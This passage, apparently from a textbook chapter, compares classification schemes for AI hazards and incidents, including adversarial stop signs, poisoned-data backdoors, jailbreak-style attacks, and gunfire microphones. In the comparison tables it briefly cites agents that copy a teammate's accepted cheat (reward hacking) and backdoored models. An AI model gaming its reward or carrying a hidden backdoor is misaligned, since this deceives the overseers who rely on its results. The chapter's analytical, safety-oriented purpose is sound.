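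Risks are often classified as "other" because their descriptions are vague. One framework lists "resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift" as a single risk, which Slattery and colleagues use as an example of unclear timing. Adversarial attacks and distribution shift belong in different columns of the four-class table, so an analyst should split the entry before labeling it.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, worked from recorded events instead. After studying more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, Hoffmann identified six mechanisms:

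| Mechanism | Intentional? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes, by the developer | An app for making fake nude pictures |
| Misuse | Yes, by the user | Cloned celebrity voices reading hateful messages |
| Attack on the system | Yes, by an attacker | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
| AI failure | No | Face recognition that leads to a wrongful arrest |
| Failure of human oversight | No | A driver who stops watching a partly automated car |
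| Integration harm | No | Scheduling software that leaves shop workers with unpredictable hours |

Hoffmann then tested the mechanisms on 200 incidents chosen at random. AI failure contributed to 89 of them. In another 48, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, because the reports didn't identify the underlying model.

Different coding rules can produce different totals from the same database. Hoffmann concludes that most incidents were unintentional, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative tagged 51% as intentional in its *AI Incident Tracker*. Hoffmann assumed that doubtful cases were unintentional, which lowers the intentional share. The collections also cover different dates, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Many of these incidents involve faked video, voices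 or pictures, so neither total indicates how often people attack car cameras.

### Three hazards in five schemes

The schemes are easiest to compare on familiar hazards, so the table uses the taped stop sign, the yellow-square backdoor and the agents that copied a teammate's accepted cheat. For the backdoor and the agents, it classifies the weakness inside the finished model.

| Scheme | Taped sign | Backdoor from poisoned pictures | Agents that copy a cheat |
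|---|---|---|---|
| Four-class table | External, intentional | Internal, intentional | Internal, unintentional |
| Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet | Environment, malicious | System, malicious | System, accidental |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Intentional: physical adversarial example | Intentional: poisoning | Unintended: reward hacking |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional, after deployment | Human, intentional, before deployment | AI, intentional, after deployment |
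| Hoffmann | Attack | Attack | AI failure |

All five schemes treat the tape as an intentional hazard and, where they record origin, as one from outside. The backdoor is harder to place consistently. Siva Kumar and colleagues have one entry for poisoned training data and another for a supplier who delivers a model with a backdoor, although the finished models may behave identically. In Hoffmann's scheme, the backdoor would be harm by design if the company itself had wanted it.

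The schemes disagree about the copying agents because Slattery and colleagues' definition of "intentional" also covers an AI's pursuit of a goal, while the other schemes reserve the word for people. A company that merged two hazard lists by their "intentional" labels could therefore assign the copying agents to a security team, which would look for a nonexistent attacker. Before merging lists, the company should check whose intention each label describes.

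### Hazards without a class

To look for gaps in a classification, an analyst can take someone else's list and try to place every entry. The 17 kinds of failure in Siva Kumar and colleagues' list fit the four-class table like this:

| Place in the four-class table | Kinds of failure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| External, intentional | Altered inputs, physical adversarial examples, exploits of ordinary software flaws | 3 |
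| Internal, intentional | Poisoning, supply-chain attacks, backdoors | 3 |
| External, unintentional | Distributional shifts, common corruptions | 2 |
| Internal, unintentional | Reward hacking, side effects, incomplete testing | 3 |
| Either unintentional class | Natural adversarial examples | 1 |
| No clear place | Model stealing, three ways of extracting training data, reprogramming | 5 |

The last five are a problem because the table counts a cause as intentional only if someone wants the system to misbehave. A thief who copies a model by sending it thousands of ordinary questions wants correct answers. Someone who reprograms an image classifier to solve CAPTCHAs also wants it to work well. If the specification forbids disclosing training data or serving such requests, the system has misbehaved and the cause is external and intentional, but otherwise the table has no class for these cases.

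Comparing the schemes in the other direction also reveals gaps, since the 17 kinds include nothing for a false satellite position or for a model that answers the same question differently on different days. No list is likely to be complete. Slattery and colleagues divide AI risks into 24 subjects, and the frameworks they collected cover an average of 8.

Misuse is a larger gap. When someone asks a picture generator for a fake photograph of a neighbour and gets a convincing one, nobody has attacked the generator, the request was ordinary, and the model has made no mistake.

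*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a risk scheme for public AI services in India, treats a malicious deepfake as a consequence of a design flaw, the lack of adequate safeguards. As a rule of thumb, it includes a risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce that risk. In the four-class table, the missing safeguard would be an internal weakness and the user's request an external, intentional trigger.

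The rule of thumb usefully stops developers from blaming everything on users, but it stretches the idea of a flaw. Hoffmann points out that a model can't reliably recognise malicious intent, so a safeguard that stops it from writing phishing emails will probably block some honest emails too. Under the rule, the ability to write emails is itself a flaw if refusing all emails would reduce the risk.

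It is better to judge misuse by the system's specification. If the specification rules out fake photographs of private people, producing one is a failure, and the analyst can record both the request and the weakness that allowed it. If it doesn't, the team should keep a separate list of harmful uses and decide which ones to forbid. That list may be short for a runway detector but longer than the hazard table for a general-purpose assistant.

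Some cases that look like misuse do fit the table. Hoffmann describes trolls who reported harmless TikTok videos in large numbers until the moderation software removed them. Hoffmann classifies this as misuse, but it also fits the external, intentional class because the trolls' false reports caused the software's error.

### Harm from the wider setting

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), object to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and the person or system that took it. They leave out what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risks, which arise from the way a technology and its social setting shape each other. The same objection applies to the four-class table, which requires an origin that such harms may not have.

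Chicago's gunfire-detecting microphones are a good example of Hoffmann's integration harms. After the police introduced them, officers went out on about 70 resulting calls a day, twice as many as before. According to a 2024 evaluation, they then responded more slowly to emergency phone calls and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. Even a correct detection can cause this harm, because it uses officers' time.

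A wider system boundary can solve this problem. The microphones alone have no fault to record, but the dispatch service as a whole has an internal, unintentional one, because someone added a source of calls without adding officers or deciding which calls should wait. The police chief can act on that entry, although the microphone manufacturer can't.

The solution depends on someone being in charge of the larger system. Nobody runs the labour market or the competition between AI companies, so an entry that treats either as the system has no owner. Schemes for engineers usually leave out harms from such systems. Aggarwal and colleagues exclude job losses and digital addiction because technical changes alone can't solve them, and Hoffmann excludes effects that don't occur as separate incidents, such as AI's energy use. A product's hazard table can reasonably omit these harms too, as long as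 the omission is noted.

### Incidents with several causes

Another objection is that incidents seldom have a single cause. Hoffmann's labels total more than 200 for 200 incidents because several mechanisms can contribute to the same incident. For example, attackers often break a model's safeguards to misuse it, and a model's mistake does more harm when the person supervising it fails to notice.

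Classifying each fault separately, as the four-class table requires, answers part of the objection. Aviation investigators go further and use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to look for causes at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and the organisation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites this system as an example of how detailed incident records can reveal patterns and guide corrections.

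The four levels work well for one of Hoffmann's cases. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, reviewers confirmed more than half of those as invalid, and the British government cancelled visas as a result. The causes could be sorted like this:

| Level | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Unsafe act | Reviewers declared tests invalid on weak evidence |
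| Condition behind it | People tend to trust a machine's judgement |
| Supervision | Nobody acted on the implausible 97% |
| Organisation | The company relied on software that it hadn't tested well enough |

An analyst who drew the boundary around the software would record its high flagging rate as an internal weakness and treat the reviewers as part of the environment. If the boundary enclosed the whole checking procedure, all four causes would be internal. Better software would have helped, but so would a supervisor who stopped the process when almost every candidate appeared to have cheated.

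Reports often leave some causes uncertain. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures, which encourages analysts to record potential or likely causes alongside known ones. Analysts can then keep a good guess without presenting it as a finding. By contrast, Slattery and colleagues use "other" both for risks that fit several answers and for risks with no clear answer, so a hazard with two well-understood causes can get the same label as one whose cause is unclear.

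### Does the label change what anyone does?

The simplest way to find out whether a label is useful is to change it and see what else in the row has to change. Suppose the runway marking in the hazard table were worn rather than doctored. The team would then photograph worn markings at many airports and count the detector's errors, instead of searching for the pattern that fools it most, so the intention label is useful there. If changing a label doesn't affect the test, the defence or who is responsible, the team can stop arguing about it.

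Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft engineers who build machine-learning systems now have a threat model to help them identify threats before release, and that the company's security incident responders now have a standard process for classifying newly discovered weaknesses. This is good evidence that a classification can change procedures, but not that fewer systems failed afterwards.

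Intent can also change how a team records a risk. Safety engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody can measure the probability of a cyberattack. Ladkin proposes dividing an attack into five stages and estimating, for each possible stage, the chance that the attacker has already reached the next one. A team would then record a list of estimates for an attack but a single risk figure for an accident, and the two wouldn't fit in the same column of a spreadsheet.

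A hazard's origin helps show where a repair is possible, but not who should pay for it or carry it out. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) draws on 202 incidents, records causes and responsible entities separately, and argues that schemes without such details can't guide prevention. If a wrong runway coordinate spoils the training labels, the resulting weakness is internal to the detector, but the mistake may belong to whoever maintains the coordinate database. The hazard table therefore needs a column for the owner of each hazard.

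The classification also needs dates, because its four classes don't cover timing. Slattery and colleagues classify risks by when they occur, while Aggarwal and colleagues classify them by when they originate and separate a system's rollout from its everyday use. Aggarwal and colleagues would count biased training data in a loan system as a development risk, even though it harms applicants only once the system is running.

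In the tracker, 2% of incidents are labelled as occurring before deployment, compared with 13% of the risks in the Repository. Incidents are usually reported because somebody was harmed, which seldom happens before release, so the low figure doesn't mean that development is safe. Slattery and colleagues concede that a simple before-and-after division fits poorly when developers keep retraining and updating a model.

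Recording two dates for each hazard, when its cause entered the system and when it first did harm, avoids most of this confusion. If poisoned pictures arrived in March and a car first missed a stop sign in November, the team can use the March date to identify which versions of the model to withdraw. November is only when someone first noticed a failure, so the team should check the logs of every affected car back to the release of the first poisoned version.
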